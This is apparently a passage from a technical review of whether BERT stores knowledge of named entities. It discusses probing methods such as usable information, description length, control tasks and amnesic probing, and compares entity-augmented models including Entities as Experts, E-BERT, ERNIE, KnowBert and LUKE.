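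If the set contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller set, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. BERT's layers may do something similar for entities. A linear classifier might distinguish the film from the god much more easily using BERT's hidden states than using only the words of the passage. The difference would come from the weights that turn the words into hidden states, so any stored knowledge must be in those weights.

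Part of the usable information in a hidden state is just the name. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only what is usable beyond some other variable. For entities, the natural choice of variable is the name. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Thor" refers to the film half the time, the comic-book character 30% of the time and the god 20%. The name alone then leaves 1.49 bits of uncertainty. If the best linear classifier on frozen BERT lowers the average penalty to 0.60 bits, the hidden states provide 0.89 bits beyond the name. If the best linear classifier on a BERT with random weights lowers it only to 1.20 bits, 0.29 of those 0.89 bits are available without pretraining, because the network mixes neighbouring words into each vector. The other 0.60 bits depend on what BERT learned.

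These quantities still have to be estimated from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the possible error shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the set of methods. A classifier with 700,000 rows is very complex, and many of its entities are rare, so estimates for the rare ones would be poor. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead measures what a learner can extract from a fixed amount of data. This measure need not obey the data-processing inequality, so a learner can extract more from a representation than from the text it came from.

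### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use data compression to measure how easily a probe can extract information from hidden states. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe shortens the message because a label to which it gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit to send, and a label to which it gives 0.99 takes about 0.014. But Bob needs the probe too, and a probe that has memorised thousands of labels takes many bits to send.

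One way to charge for the probe is the variational code:

$$L^{\text{var}} = D_{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_j \mid x_j)}\Big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the probe's weights, $\alpha$ is a distribution over them that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The sum runs over the labels $y_j$ and their hidden states $x_j$. The first term is the code length of the probe. A weight that needs a precise value adds a lot to this length, and one whose value hardly matters adds almost nothing. The second term is the code length of the labels given the probe.

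The other way, the online code, never sends the probe at all:

$$L^{\text{online}} = m \log_2 K + \sum_{b \geq 2} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

Alice divides the labels into blocks. She sends the $m$ labels of the first block without a probe, using $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. She encodes each later block $b$ with $q_b$, a probe trained on all the earlier blocks. The receiver trains the same probe on the same labels and uses it to decode the block. A probe that learns the task from few examples gives a short code. In the experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the total sent roughly doubled with each block.

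One of the experiments tests only for an entity's type (one of 18, such as person or place), not its identity. It uses ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. The random version keeps ELMo's trained word vectors and replaces the weights above them with random ones.

| Hidden states | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 92.3% | 40 kilobits | 40 kilobits |
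| First layer above them, random weights | 93.5% | 34 kilobits | 35 kilobits |
| First layer above them, trained weights | 95.0% | 27 kilobits | 27 kilobits |

The trained layer is barely more accurate than the random one, but their code lengths differ by about a fifth, so training did make entity types easier to extract. However, a random layer already provides nearly half of the saving in code length over plain word vectors, so a context-sensitive answer is not proof of pretrained knowledge.

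Broscheit reports no code length for the entity classifier, but a rough calculation suggests that the classifier's weights would account for a large part of it. At one bit for each of its 538 million weights, the matrix would take 61 bits for each of the 8.8 million training passages. Identifying one entity from a list of 700,000 takes about 19 bits, so 61 bits are enough to encode three labels per passage directly. A variational code would use fewer bits for weights that don't matter, and measuring how many fewer would be informative.

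### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) suggests testing a probe on a control task that it can solve only by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag in every context, so "run" might always be a preposition. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

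On ELMo's hidden states, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may reflect its capacity to memorise. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised it to 16.6, with 97.2% on the real tags and 80.6% on the random ones.

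For an entity classifier, the control would give each name a random entity. "Thor" might always mean a railway station in Lisbon, whether the sentence is about cinema or rain. The figures in this example are invented:

| Classifier on frozen BERT | Real entities | Random entities | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, 768 free weights per entity | 68% | 60% | 8 points |
| Restricted matrix, 10 free weights per entity | 61% | 24% | 37 points |

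The full matrix is more accurate, but it learns arbitrary pairings almost as well as true ones, so its 68% accuracy is weak evidence about BERT. The restricted matrix can memorise little, so its 61% accuracy must depend more on how BERT arranges the hidden states, for instance by placing films near other films.

The selectivity test suits entities less well than parts of speech. A probe can learn that the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, so it need not memorise every noun. No such rule links "Oxford" to its two entities, and since BERT has no entity identifiers, any classifier must memorise which row belongs to which vectors. Its selectivity could be low even if BERT encoded a great deal about both Oxfords. Ambiguous names would give a fairer test, because a classifier that has memorised only the usual meaning will fail on the others. Pimentel and colleagues object more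 generally to penalising memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on Hewitt and Liang's further assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had ranked it the most selective. The hidden states themselves may therefore help with a control task, because they make it easy to identify each word, which is all a probe needs to memorise its tag.

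Code length separates real tags from random ones better than accuracy does. In Voita and Titov's results for ELMo's first layer, a probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the code for the random tags was more than five times as long (470 kilobits compared with 85). On ELMo's plain word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but their code was still longer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe, so code length has not replaced it.

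### Decodable does not mean used

A probe may extract information that BERT encodes but never uses. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) calls this a main limitation of probing, since the probe and the model are trained in separate steps. The review cites work in which models encoded sentence properties that were useless for the task they were trained on.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) directly tested whether BERT-base uses the properties that a classifier can predict from its hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the last hidden states, then removed the directions that the classifier relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the remaining vectors to BERT's output layer and counted how many words it still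 predicted correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT's output layer seems to use entity type, such as whether something is a person or a place. A probe labelled 93.5% of tokens correctly with one of 19 labels, compared with 86.1% for always guessing the most common label. Removing the type information reduced BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 83.1%, while removing 133 random directions reduced it only to 92.6%. These accuracies are high because BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the words were hidden, removing the type information reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 48.4%, compared with 56.9% for the random control.

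A trained probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but removing that information left word prediction unchanged. Across the six properties studied, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) criticized the removal method after repeating three of the grammatical experiments. In two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so those results don't show whether the model uses the property. The original method had deleted hundreds of directions. Mean projection and LEACE delete only one per label, and they produced smaller drops in performance that clearly exceeded the random control in all three experiments. Dobrzeniecka and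 colleagues did not repeat the entity experiment because its data were unavailable. Its result is probably more reliable than the others, since it removed far fewer directions and the random control did little harm.

This procedure can't be applied directly to entity identity, because removing even one direction for each of 700,000 entities would erase all 768 dimensions of a BERT-base hidden state. A workable version would take one ambiguous name at a time, such as Thor, remove the few directions that separate the film from the god, and check whether BERT still completes "Thor was directed by ____" with a name. Until someone does this, an accurate entity classifier shows that the distinction is available, but not whether BERT uses it to answer questions about the film.

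### How much the added weights could store

The classifier has about five times as many weights as BERT-base, so it could store a great deal by itself. Heinzerling and Inui (2021) show how much a network can learn from this kind of training without pretraining.

Heinzerling and Inui turned Wikidata facts into five million simple statements, such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", using one template for each of the 100 most frequent relations. They then trained networks to fill in the last entity from a list of one million. RoBERTa-base with random initial weights learned 97% of the statements, more than the pretrained version did. An output layer for one million entities has about 768 million weights of its own, and they did not try to equalise such differences between their designs. They also trained the whole network and tested it on the same statements, whereas Broscheit trained only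 the classifier in the frozen stage and tested on new text. Heinzerling and Inui's result therefore shows what training can put into a network, and it means that a large store of correct answers is not a sign of pretraining.

In another experiment, Heinzerling and Inui represented six million entities as vectors and varied the size of the network. For each fact, the network had to produce a vector close to the correct entity's. A 55-million-parameter network could hold one million facts at 80% accuracy, and a 160-million-parameter network could hold seven million. Heinzerling and Inui describe this growth as linear, but it is not proportional, since about three times the parameters held seven times the facts.

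*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four from the work it reviews. Whether capacity grows linearly with model size is still disputed. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that the studies reporting linear growth did not tune and train their models enough for the larger ones to reach capacity.

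If Broscheit's matrix could hold 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 55 to 100 million arbitrary name-entity pairs, or roughly 80 to 140 names per entity. These bits-per-weight estimates come from whole Transformers, and a linear layer on top of frozen vectors may well hold much less. Even at a tenth of that capacity, the matrix could store several names per entity, and BERT would only need to supply a distinguishable vector for each name.

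### The controls a frozen classifier needs

Broscheit's results table contains no control that removes BERT's knowledge. These are the ones that would help most, with the nearest results available:

| Control | What it isolates | Nearest existing result |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | What the labels, the classifier and the network's design achieve without pretraining | Voita and Titov, entity types in ELMo: 93.5%, against 95.0% for trained weights |
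| One fixed vector per word | What the name gives away without context | Voita and Titov, same task: 92.3% |
| Most frequent entity for each name | What memorising the usual meaning achieves | Haffoudhi and colleagues, marked names in AIDA: four to five points below the frozen-stage classifiers |
| Entities or names absent from training | Whether success needs a label for each case | None for this classifier |
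| A classifier of limited size | How much depends on room to memorise | Hewitt and Liang, parts of speech |

A trained readout should first be tested on a network with random weights, which may show much of the same effect. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for signs of memorised text inside Pythia-70M, a small GPT-style model, and a version with random weights produced about three-fifths of the average effect. Only the pattern across layers separated the two networks. The effect was strongest in the fourth layer of the trained network, while in the random one it peaked in the first layer and then faded. Running an entity classifier at several layers of both a trained and a random network would therefore show more than comparing them only at the top layer.

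A classifier with a fixed list of entities can't correctly identify an entity it wasn't trained on, because that entity's row is untrained. A test could instead withhold one of an entity's names, for example by training the classifier on mentions of a Spanish basketball team as "Saski Baskonia" and testing it on mentions of the team as "Taugrés". A correct link would mean that BERT, or the surrounding words, had connected the two names. Alternatively, researchers could train a probe to judge whether two mentions refer to the same entity, then test it on different entities. Such a probe has no row for any entity, so it has nowhere to store individual identities.

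The classifier can be made smaller by factoring its matrix into two thin ones, as Hewitt and Liang do. With ten numbers per entity, it would shrink from 538 million weights to about seven million. A further run should keep BERT frozen through the AIDA stage as well.

Simple controls like these are now common elsewhere. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested whether a probe on a small model could tell if a conclusion followed from its premises. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.96, compared with 0.76 for a measure of word overlap and 0.64 for a separate frozen text encoder. The probe found something that the words alone did not reveal.

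The classifier's results on new text support Broscheit's interpretation against these objections. A matrix that had only memorised its training passages would fail on new ones, but the classifier trained with BERT frozen did reasonably well on Reuters stories outside its training data. To link a new mention of the film correctly, BERT must place its hidden state close to those of earlier mentions of the film and away from those of the god.

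Heinzerling and Inui provide the best evidence that pretraining matters here. They trained RoBERTa-base to memorise 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O", along with 100,000 about where the same people died, so that the network could not succeed by linking each person to a single place. When they reworded the questions, the pretrained network still got 95% right with an added ellipsis, but only 35% with "S, who is from O" and 20% with "S is from O". Training on five to 500 examples of the new wording, depending on how different it was, usually restored accuracy. The network without pretraining did much worse, staying between 1% and 4% on the least similar wordings even after 500 examples.

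Both networks had memorised the same facts, so the difference lay in what pretraining had taught one of them about language. Pretraining may help Broscheit's classifier in the same way. The classifier may succeed on new text because BERT recognises similar contexts, which lets a label learned in one sentence carry over to another, even if BERT had stored nothing about the film before the classifier was trained. Belinkov advises researchers to make relative claims about how easily a probe can extract a property. For the frozen classifier, the claim would be that pretrained BERT makes entities easier to learn than a random network does. Running the same classifier on both would test this.

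## Whether entity supervision helps other tasks

If training BERT to name entities gives it knowledge it can use elsewhere, BERT should also get better at other tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or translating a news story. Broscheit tested this and found almost no benefit. Later models that received entity information in a different way did improve on other tasks, and comparing the designs helps explain why.

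### Joining BERT to an entity-trained BERT

For most tasks, Broscheit concatenated the outputs of plain BERT and the BERT trained on Wikipedia's entity labels. The comparison system concatenated the outputs of two plain BERTs, so both systems were the same size and any consistent difference between them should come from the entity training. Broscheit then trained each system for three passes over the task's examples.

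Nine of the tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The others are SQuAD 2 (answering questions about a passage), SWAG (identifying the most likely continuation of a described situation), and English-to-German translation. For translation, a single BERT, with or without entity training, encoded the English, and a new Transformer generated the German.

| Task | Plain BERTs | With entity-trained BERT |
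|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 59.92 | 59.97 |
| SST-2 (is the review positive?) | 92.73 | 92.43 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 89.16 | 90.13 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 89.90 | 89.60 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 91.64 | 91.21 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 84.96 | 84.78 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 91.21 | 91.15 |
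| RTE (does a short text imply a statement?) | 71.48 | 73.64 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 56.33 | 56.33 |
| SQuAD 2 (two scores) | 76.89 / 73.83 | 76.36 / 73.46 |
| SWAG | 80.70 | 80.76 |
| English to German (BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations) | 22.51 | 22.20 |

Most differences are below half a point, and they go in both directions. Only the RTE score changed by more than one point. These results are for the version with 700,000 entities, and Broscheit saw the same pattern with the later version.

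The gain on RTE probably amounts to six questions. Broscheit reports only percentages, but 71.48 and 73.64 match 198 and 204 correct answers out of 277, the usual size of RTE's development set, if the percentages were truncated rather than rounded. The WNLI score fits 40 out of 71 in the same way. Six questions is a small margin because two separately trained models usually disagree on a fair number of answers. Even if entity training had corrected seven answers and spoiled only one, the difference would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

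Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) found something similar with ERNIE, a version of BERT that takes entity vectors as an extra input. ERNIE scored 68.8 on RTE and BERT scored 66.4, which makes luck a little less likely as an explanation. Extra knowledge might matter more on RTE because it has only about 2,500 training examples, compared with 392,000 for MNLI. But on STS-B, another small dataset, ERNIE scored 83.2 and BERT 85.8. Zhang and colleagues describe the results on small datasets as unstable, and ERNIE and BERT were almost level on the large ones.

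Broscheit offers three possible explanations for the lack of improvement and leaves them to future research:

- The same entities may appear in a task's training and test examples, so that a model without entity knowledge can learn what it needs from the task itself.
- Entities may be too rare in the training examples to make a difference.
- The tasks may not require entity knowledge, because other clues in the text are enough.

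The last of these seems likely for much of GLUE. A reader can tell that "The firm moved from Leeds to York" implies "The firm left Leeds" without knowing anything about either city. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that GLUE doesn't require outside knowledge. But SQuAD 2 and translation involve many names, and Broscheit's experiments can't show whether the cause lies in those tasks or in the model. The downstream systems discarded the entity classifier that sat on top of BERT during training, so they couldn't use whatever information about particular entities its 700,000 rows held.

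### A memory in the middle of the network

Entities as Experts, the model that Févry and colleagues built with a vector for each of a million entities, allows a more direct test. It has 12 Transformer layers like BERT-base, but it consults its entity vectors after the fourth layer and uses what it finds in the remaining eight. It processes a text as follows:

1. The first four layers compute hidden states for the tokens, as in BERT.
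2. A small classifier labels each token as the beginning of a mention, the inside of one, or neither.
3. For each mention $m$, the model joins the hidden states of its first and last tokens, $x_s$ and $x_t$, and multiplies them by a trained matrix $W_f$. The result, $h_m$, has 256 numbers, like the entity vectors.
4. The model takes the dot product of $h_m$ with every entity vector $v_j$ and turns the scores into weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to one.
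5. It averages the entity vectors with these weights, uses another matrix, $W_b$, to convert the average back to the size of a hidden state, and adds it to the state at the mention's first token.
6. The other eight layers process the updated states, so that any token in the passage can draw on the retrieved information.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$h_m = W_f\,[x_s ; x_t], \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(v_j \cdot h_m)}{\sum_k \exp(v_k \cdot h_m)}, \qquad x_s' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(x_s + W_b \sum_j \alpha_j v_j\Big)$$

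where LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard range. During training the sums cover all the entities, and afterwards only the 100 best matches for each mention. Ten would do almost as well. Using only the single best match lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 43.2% to 40.1%.

Févry and colleagues trained the model from scratch on 32 million Wikipedia passages to simultaneously find mentions, choose the right entity wherever Wikipedia has a link, and fill in hidden words. They hid every word in a fifth of the mentions, so the model had to predict whole names from context.

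They trained several comparison models on the same passages, with the same mentions hidden. One is an ordinary 12-layer network trained only to fill in words. Another adds an entity classifier after the last layer, much as Broscheit did. A third has the memory after the fourth layer but is trained without labels for which entity each mention refers to. The table gives percent accuracy on hidden mention words, on the T-REx and ConceptNet parts of LAMA, and on TriviaQA.

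| Model | Parameters | Hidden words | T-REx | ConceptNet | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in words, 12 layers | 110 million | 45.0 | 29.7 | 10.4 | not reported |
| Fills in words, 24 layers | 340 million | 53.4 | 31.4 | 12.4 | not reported |
| Entity classifier on top | 366 million | 45.0 | 31.8 | 10.3 | 37.7 |
| Memory in the middle, no entity labels | 366 million | 46.9 | 30.0 | 10.6 | not reported |
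| Memory in the middle, with entity labels | 367 million | 56.9 | 37.4 | 10.7 | 43.2 |

The classifier on top did not improve the prediction of hidden words and added only about two points on T-REx. The memory in the middle added nearly 12 points on hidden words and almost eight on T-REx, with almost the same number of parameters. It even beat the 24-layer network on hidden words, although its perplexity, which penalizes confident mistakes, was slightly worse (11.0 against 10.3).

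The position matters because a Transformer computes from the bottom up. A classifier on top scores entities from the final hidden state, and nothing flows back down. The output layer fills in a blank from the same hidden state, without using the entity vectors. So even if an actor's vector has come to lie close to the vectors for the characters the actor played, that information can't reach the blank. The classifier can help the layers below it only during training, when its errors lead to adjustments in their weights, and the unchanged score on hidden words shows that this did little for word prediction. With the memory in the middle, the retrieved vector becomes part of the hidden state, and eight more layers can pass it from the mention to the blank.

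The gains depended on the entity labels as well as the memory's position. A memory with the same capacity in the same place, but trained without the labels, improved only slightly on the ordinary network. Févry and colleagues conclude that the model learns from the labels how to divide its storage among entities.

### Answering trivia questions from memory

Févry and colleagues fine-tuned each model on TriviaQA's training questions and had it choose the answer from the list of entities, without access to any documents. One question was which *Dr. Who* villain Roger Delgado, Anthony Ainley and Eric Roberts have all played. The answer, The Master, occurs only 38 times in the model's training data, but probably in passages that also name at least one of the actors. The model with the memory answered correctly, while T5, a text-generating model with 11 billion parameters, answered "mr. daleks".

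Both models with entity vectors could recognise the actors' names, but only the one with the memory could use the actors' vectors while working out the answer. It scored 43.2% on the development questions, compared with 37.7% for the model with a classifier on top. On WebQuestions, a second question set, the scores were 39.0% and 33.4%. The largest T5, with 30 times as many parameters as the memory model, scored 42.3% on TriviaQA. T5 reached 53.3% after extra training on filling in likely answers from Wikipedia, so targeted training can also improve a model without an entity memory.

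To use a memory that stores facts by entity, a model must first find the right entity. Févry and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found no wrongly linked entity in 87 of them. Accuracy was much lower on the other 13. In one, about which early aviator flew a plane christened Jason, the model linked "Jason" to the hero of Greek mythology and answered "Icarus".

All these models had entity labels during their original training, so the experiment mainly tests whether entity supervision can add knowledge, not whether it can expose what BERT already had. The original BERT-base scored 31.1% on T-REx, and the network with a classifier on top scored 31.8%. The model with an entity memory scored 37.4%, which reflects information that its memory vectors learned from Wikipedia's text and links, in a network built to use them.

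### Where the entity memory did not help

On ConceptNet, LAMA's set of common-sense facts, the memory model scored 10.7%, compared with 15.6% for the original BERT-base. The memory did not cause the drop, since the ordinary 12-layer network in the same experiment scored 10.4%. Févry and colleagues attribute the drop to hiding mentions during training, because ConceptNet's answers are mostly words like "fly", "cry" and "happy", which are not entities. Their training text may also have contributed, since they used only Wikipedia, while BERT was also trained on books.

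The memory didn't help with Google-RE either (9.4%, against 9.8% for BERT-base). A third of the answers are dates, for which the memory has no vectors. When asked which international day falls on 19 September, the model answered "Pearl Harbor Remembrance Day" instead of "Talk like a pirate day". Whether entity supervision looks useful depends on the test. Averaged over LAMA's four parts, the model scored 20.0%, practically the same as BERT-large's 19.9%.

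Accuracy on TriviaQA was also much lower when the answer appeared fewer than 100 times in the training data, probably because the vectors for these rare entities had too little training. Entities outside the list of one million have no vector.

### Giving entity vectors to an unchanged BERT

Poerner and colleagues introduced E-BERT alongside LAMA-UHN, the version of LAMA without helpful names. E-BERT adds entity knowledge without further training BERT. It uses Wikipedia2Vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word and each Wikipedia page, all in the same space. The program learns these vectors by predicting which words occur near each other, which pages link to each other and which words occur around a link to a page.

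BERT can't read these vectors directly, because its own input vectors follow a different arrangement. But many ordinary words have both a Wikipedia2Vec vector and a BERT vector, and E-BERT uses these as a kind of dictionary. It looks for the matrix $W$ that brings the two as close together as possible:

$$\min_W \sum_{x} \big\| W\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{Wikipedia}}(x) - \mathcal{E}_{\text{BERT}}(x) \big\|^2$$

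The sum is over the words in both vocabularies, and $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the vector for word $x$ in each system. Wikipedia2Vec puts words and entities in the same space, so the same matrix also converts entity vectors into vectors that BERT can use as input, like word pieces. Training Wikipedia2Vec took about six hours on 32 CPUs, and fitting the matrix took almost no time.

The better version of E-BERT puts the converted vector for Jean Marais, followed by a slash, before the pieces of his name in the prompt. With BERT-base, this raised the score on LAMA's Google-RE and T-REx questions from 29.2% to 36.2%, and on LAMA-UHN from 20.2% to 31.1%. With BERT-large, the gains were smaller, from 30.6% to 34.2% and from 23.0% to 29.5%. E-BERT correctly gave French as the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, where BERT had answered Italian. The name can still lead to a wrong answer, as when E-BERT gave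 Spanish for the French actress Sylvia Lopez. A version that replaced the name with the entity vector answered correctly for Lopez, but it scored lower overall on the full LAMA because it could not use names that contain the answer.

The added information about these people comes from Wikipedia2Vec, since BERT's own weights stayed the same. BERT's layers had never processed such vectors in training, yet they turned many of them into the right answer to a question about a language or a birthplace. BERT therefore seems to have learned how to infer a person's likely native language from information about that person. It often lacked enough information about the particular person, or a way to find it from the name.

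Entity linking supports this view. Poerner and colleagues put a blank before each possible mention and used BERT's pretrained output layer to choose among the candidate entities' converted vectors. Before any training on the task, this found 62% of the correct links in AIDA's validation stories, but it also proposed many wrong ones because it had not yet learned to reject words that refer to nothing. With unconverted Wikipedia2Vec vectors, it found only 8%. Both versions used the same candidates and the same statistics on how often each name refers to each entity, so the difference must come from the alignment with BERT's word vectors, which often put the right entity's vector close enough to BERT's prediction for the blank to be chosen.

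After fine-tuning, E-BERT scored 85.0 on the AIDA test stories, compared with 79.3 for Broscheit's model. Unlike Broscheit's model, E-BERT needed a ready-made table of candidates. It scored 80.6 with unconverted vectors.

E-BERT also did well at relation classification, in which a model must name the relation that a sentence expresses between two entities, such as a film and the war it is about. On FewRel, a dataset with 80 relations and 100 training sentences for each, it scored 88.38, about the same as ERNIE's 88.32, without the additional pretraining that ERNIE needed. BERT scored 84.89 in ERNIE's experiments. E-BERT also beat plain BERT when it used only the entity vectors, without the names.

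Runge and Hovy (2020), in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, trained simple probes on eight kinds of entity vectors, including ones from BERT and Wikipedia2Vec. They made the BERT vectors by running the beginning of each entity's Wikipedia page through BERT and averaging the final hidden states. These were better than Wikipedia2Vec's for telling which of 60 types an entity belongs to (91.5% against 84.8%). Wikipedia2Vec's vectors were better for judging whether two entities are related at all (80.0% against 67.8%, with 50% for guessing). This second test was fairly demanding, because the unrelated pairs were usually made by replacing one entity with another of the same type. BERT seems to gain information about links between particular entities from Wikipedia2Vec's vectors, since it can often predict an entity's type from the text or the name.

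### ERNIE, KnowBert and LUKE

ERNIE adds entity information to BERT's upper six layers, while the lower six process only the text. Each upper layer combines the hidden state at a mention's first token with a vector for the entity the mention refers to. These vectors come from TransE, a method that learns them from a knowledge base, in this case about 24 million Wikidata facts on five million entities. A separate program links each mention to its entity. During ERNIE's extra training, some of these links are hidden and the model learns to restore them by choosing among the entities in the passage.

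ERNIE did better than BERT at classifying relations and entity types. It gained 3.4 points on FewRel, a relation dataset. Zhang and colleagues had removed the facts in FewRel's test set from the knowledge base before training, so the model couldn't look them up. ERNIE also gained about two points on TACRED, a larger relation dataset, and on Open Entity, an entity typing dataset.

*Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* (2019) describes KnowBert, which adds entity information much later, between the tenth and eleventh of BERT-base's 12 layers. For each possible mention, KnowBert takes up to 30 candidate entities from a table, scores them against the hidden states and averages the vectors of the plausible ones. It can then use the result in representing every word in the passage. The full version also adds vectors from WordNet, a dictionary of word senses, one layer later. Because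 the entity linker is part of the network, it is trained alongside ordinary word prediction.

On a test with 90,000 Wikidata facts, KnowBert with Wikipedia's vectors raised the average reciprocal rank of the right answer (1 for first place, a half for second, and so on) from 0.09 to 0.26. The gain was much smaller on LAMA, where Poerner and colleagues measured 31.7% for KnowBert and 29.2% for BERT. On the questions whose subject is in KnowBert's list of 470,000 entities, both scored 32.0%, and KnowBert led only once questions with helpful names were removed (25.1% against 22.8%). Although its training included entity linking, KnowBert scored 74.4 on the AIDA test stories, against 82.6 for the specialised linking system of Kolitsas and colleagues.

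*LUKE* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2020) adds entities to the input as separate tokens. For "Beyoncé lives in Los Angeles", the model gets the words plus one token for the singer and one for the city, and self-attention connects all of them in every layer. LUKE starts from RoBERTa-large and trains on Wikipedia by predicting masked words and masked entities, using a list of 500,000 entities.

The table shows each model's score on the two tasks they share.

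| Model | Where entity information enters | Open Entity (types) | TACRED (relations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | nowhere | 73.6 | 66.0 |
| ERNIE | layers 7 to 12 | 75.6 | 68.0 |
| KnowBert | after layer 10 | 76.1 | 71.5 |
| RoBERTa, large version | nowhere | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| LUKE | in the input | 78.2 | 72.7 |

All three entity models beat the network they started from. But RoBERTa, which has no special entity information, did about as well as KnowBert. RoBERTa is larger than BERT-base and was trained on much more text, so on these tasks a larger model trained on more text was roughly as useful as an entity memory. Some of KnowBert's lead on TACRED may also come from extra symbols in its input that give the types of the two entities.

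Using ready-made vectors can also lower accuracy. Févry and colleagues put ERNIE's and KnowBert's vectors into their own memory layer, using a smaller list of 200,000 entities and shorter training. When they kept the vectors fixed, as ERNIE and KnowBert do, the model scored 24.2% on TriviaQA with ERNIE's vectors and 30.1% with KnowBert's. It scored 30.9% and 33.2% when it learned vectors of the same sizes from random starting values. The best result, 33.9%, came from starting with KnowBert's vectors and continuing to train them.

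### Training with entities or using them at the time of the task

ERNIE and LUKE both include experiments that remove the entity input after entity training and measure how much of the benefit remains. Together with Entities as Experts, these experiments make it possible to separate the effect of entity training on a network's weights from the effect of having entity vectors available during the task.

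| Model and test | No entity training | Entity training, but no entity vectors within the network | Entity vectors within the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE on FewRel | 84.9 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| Entities as Experts on T-REx | 29.7 | 31.8 | 37.4 |
| LUKE on names in news stories | 92.4 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| LUKE on SQuAD 1.1, exact answers | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.8 |

In each case, about a quarter to a third of the gain remained without the entity vectors. Zhang and colleagues and Yamada and colleagues withheld the entity input from a model trained with it, whereas Févry and colleagues trained a separate model with a classifier on top. Still, the similar pattern offers a good explanation for Broscheit's results. The downstream systems there used a BERT with entity-trained weights but had no entity vectors, so they belong in the middle column. The effect would be even smaller on tasks that need little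 entity knowledge.

Entity vectors are also not enough by themselves. When Zhang and colleagues left out the training task that hides links, ERNIE scored only 85.6 on FewRel, even with the entity vectors in its input, apparently because the network had to learn how to use them. E-BERT avoids this by converting the vectors into a form that BERT can already use.

LUKE's gains need a different interpretation because, in four of its five tasks, the extra tokens don't identify any entity. They are blank or generic entity symbols that mark a position in the text, and the network fills them in from the surrounding words. For the test on names in news stories, the model receives one such token for every stretch of words that could be a name. A single vector that summarises a whole mention helps there, and BERT doesn't provide one when it splits a name into pieces. The tokens stand for particular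 Wikipedia entities only in SQuAD, where the gain is the smallest in the table.

More training alone doesn't explain LUKE's results. Yamada and colleagues trained RoBERTa on Wikipedia for the same number of additional steps, without entities, and its scores barely changed (92.5 on named entity recognition and 89.1 on SQuAD).

### Entity layers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still add entity layers to BERT, at least for search. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) covers programs that find passages to answer a question by computing a vector for the question and one for each passage, then returning the passages whose vectors match best. Its model, KPR, adds a layer on top of BERT that looks up the entities in the text and mixes their vectors into the text's vector.

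The entity vectors come from BERT. For each of 7.2 million entities, the procedure takes Wikipedia passages that link to the entity, replaces the name with a blank, and averages BERT's final hidden states at the blank. The vectors stay fixed while the new layer trains, so anyone can add a new entity by running a few passages through BERT.

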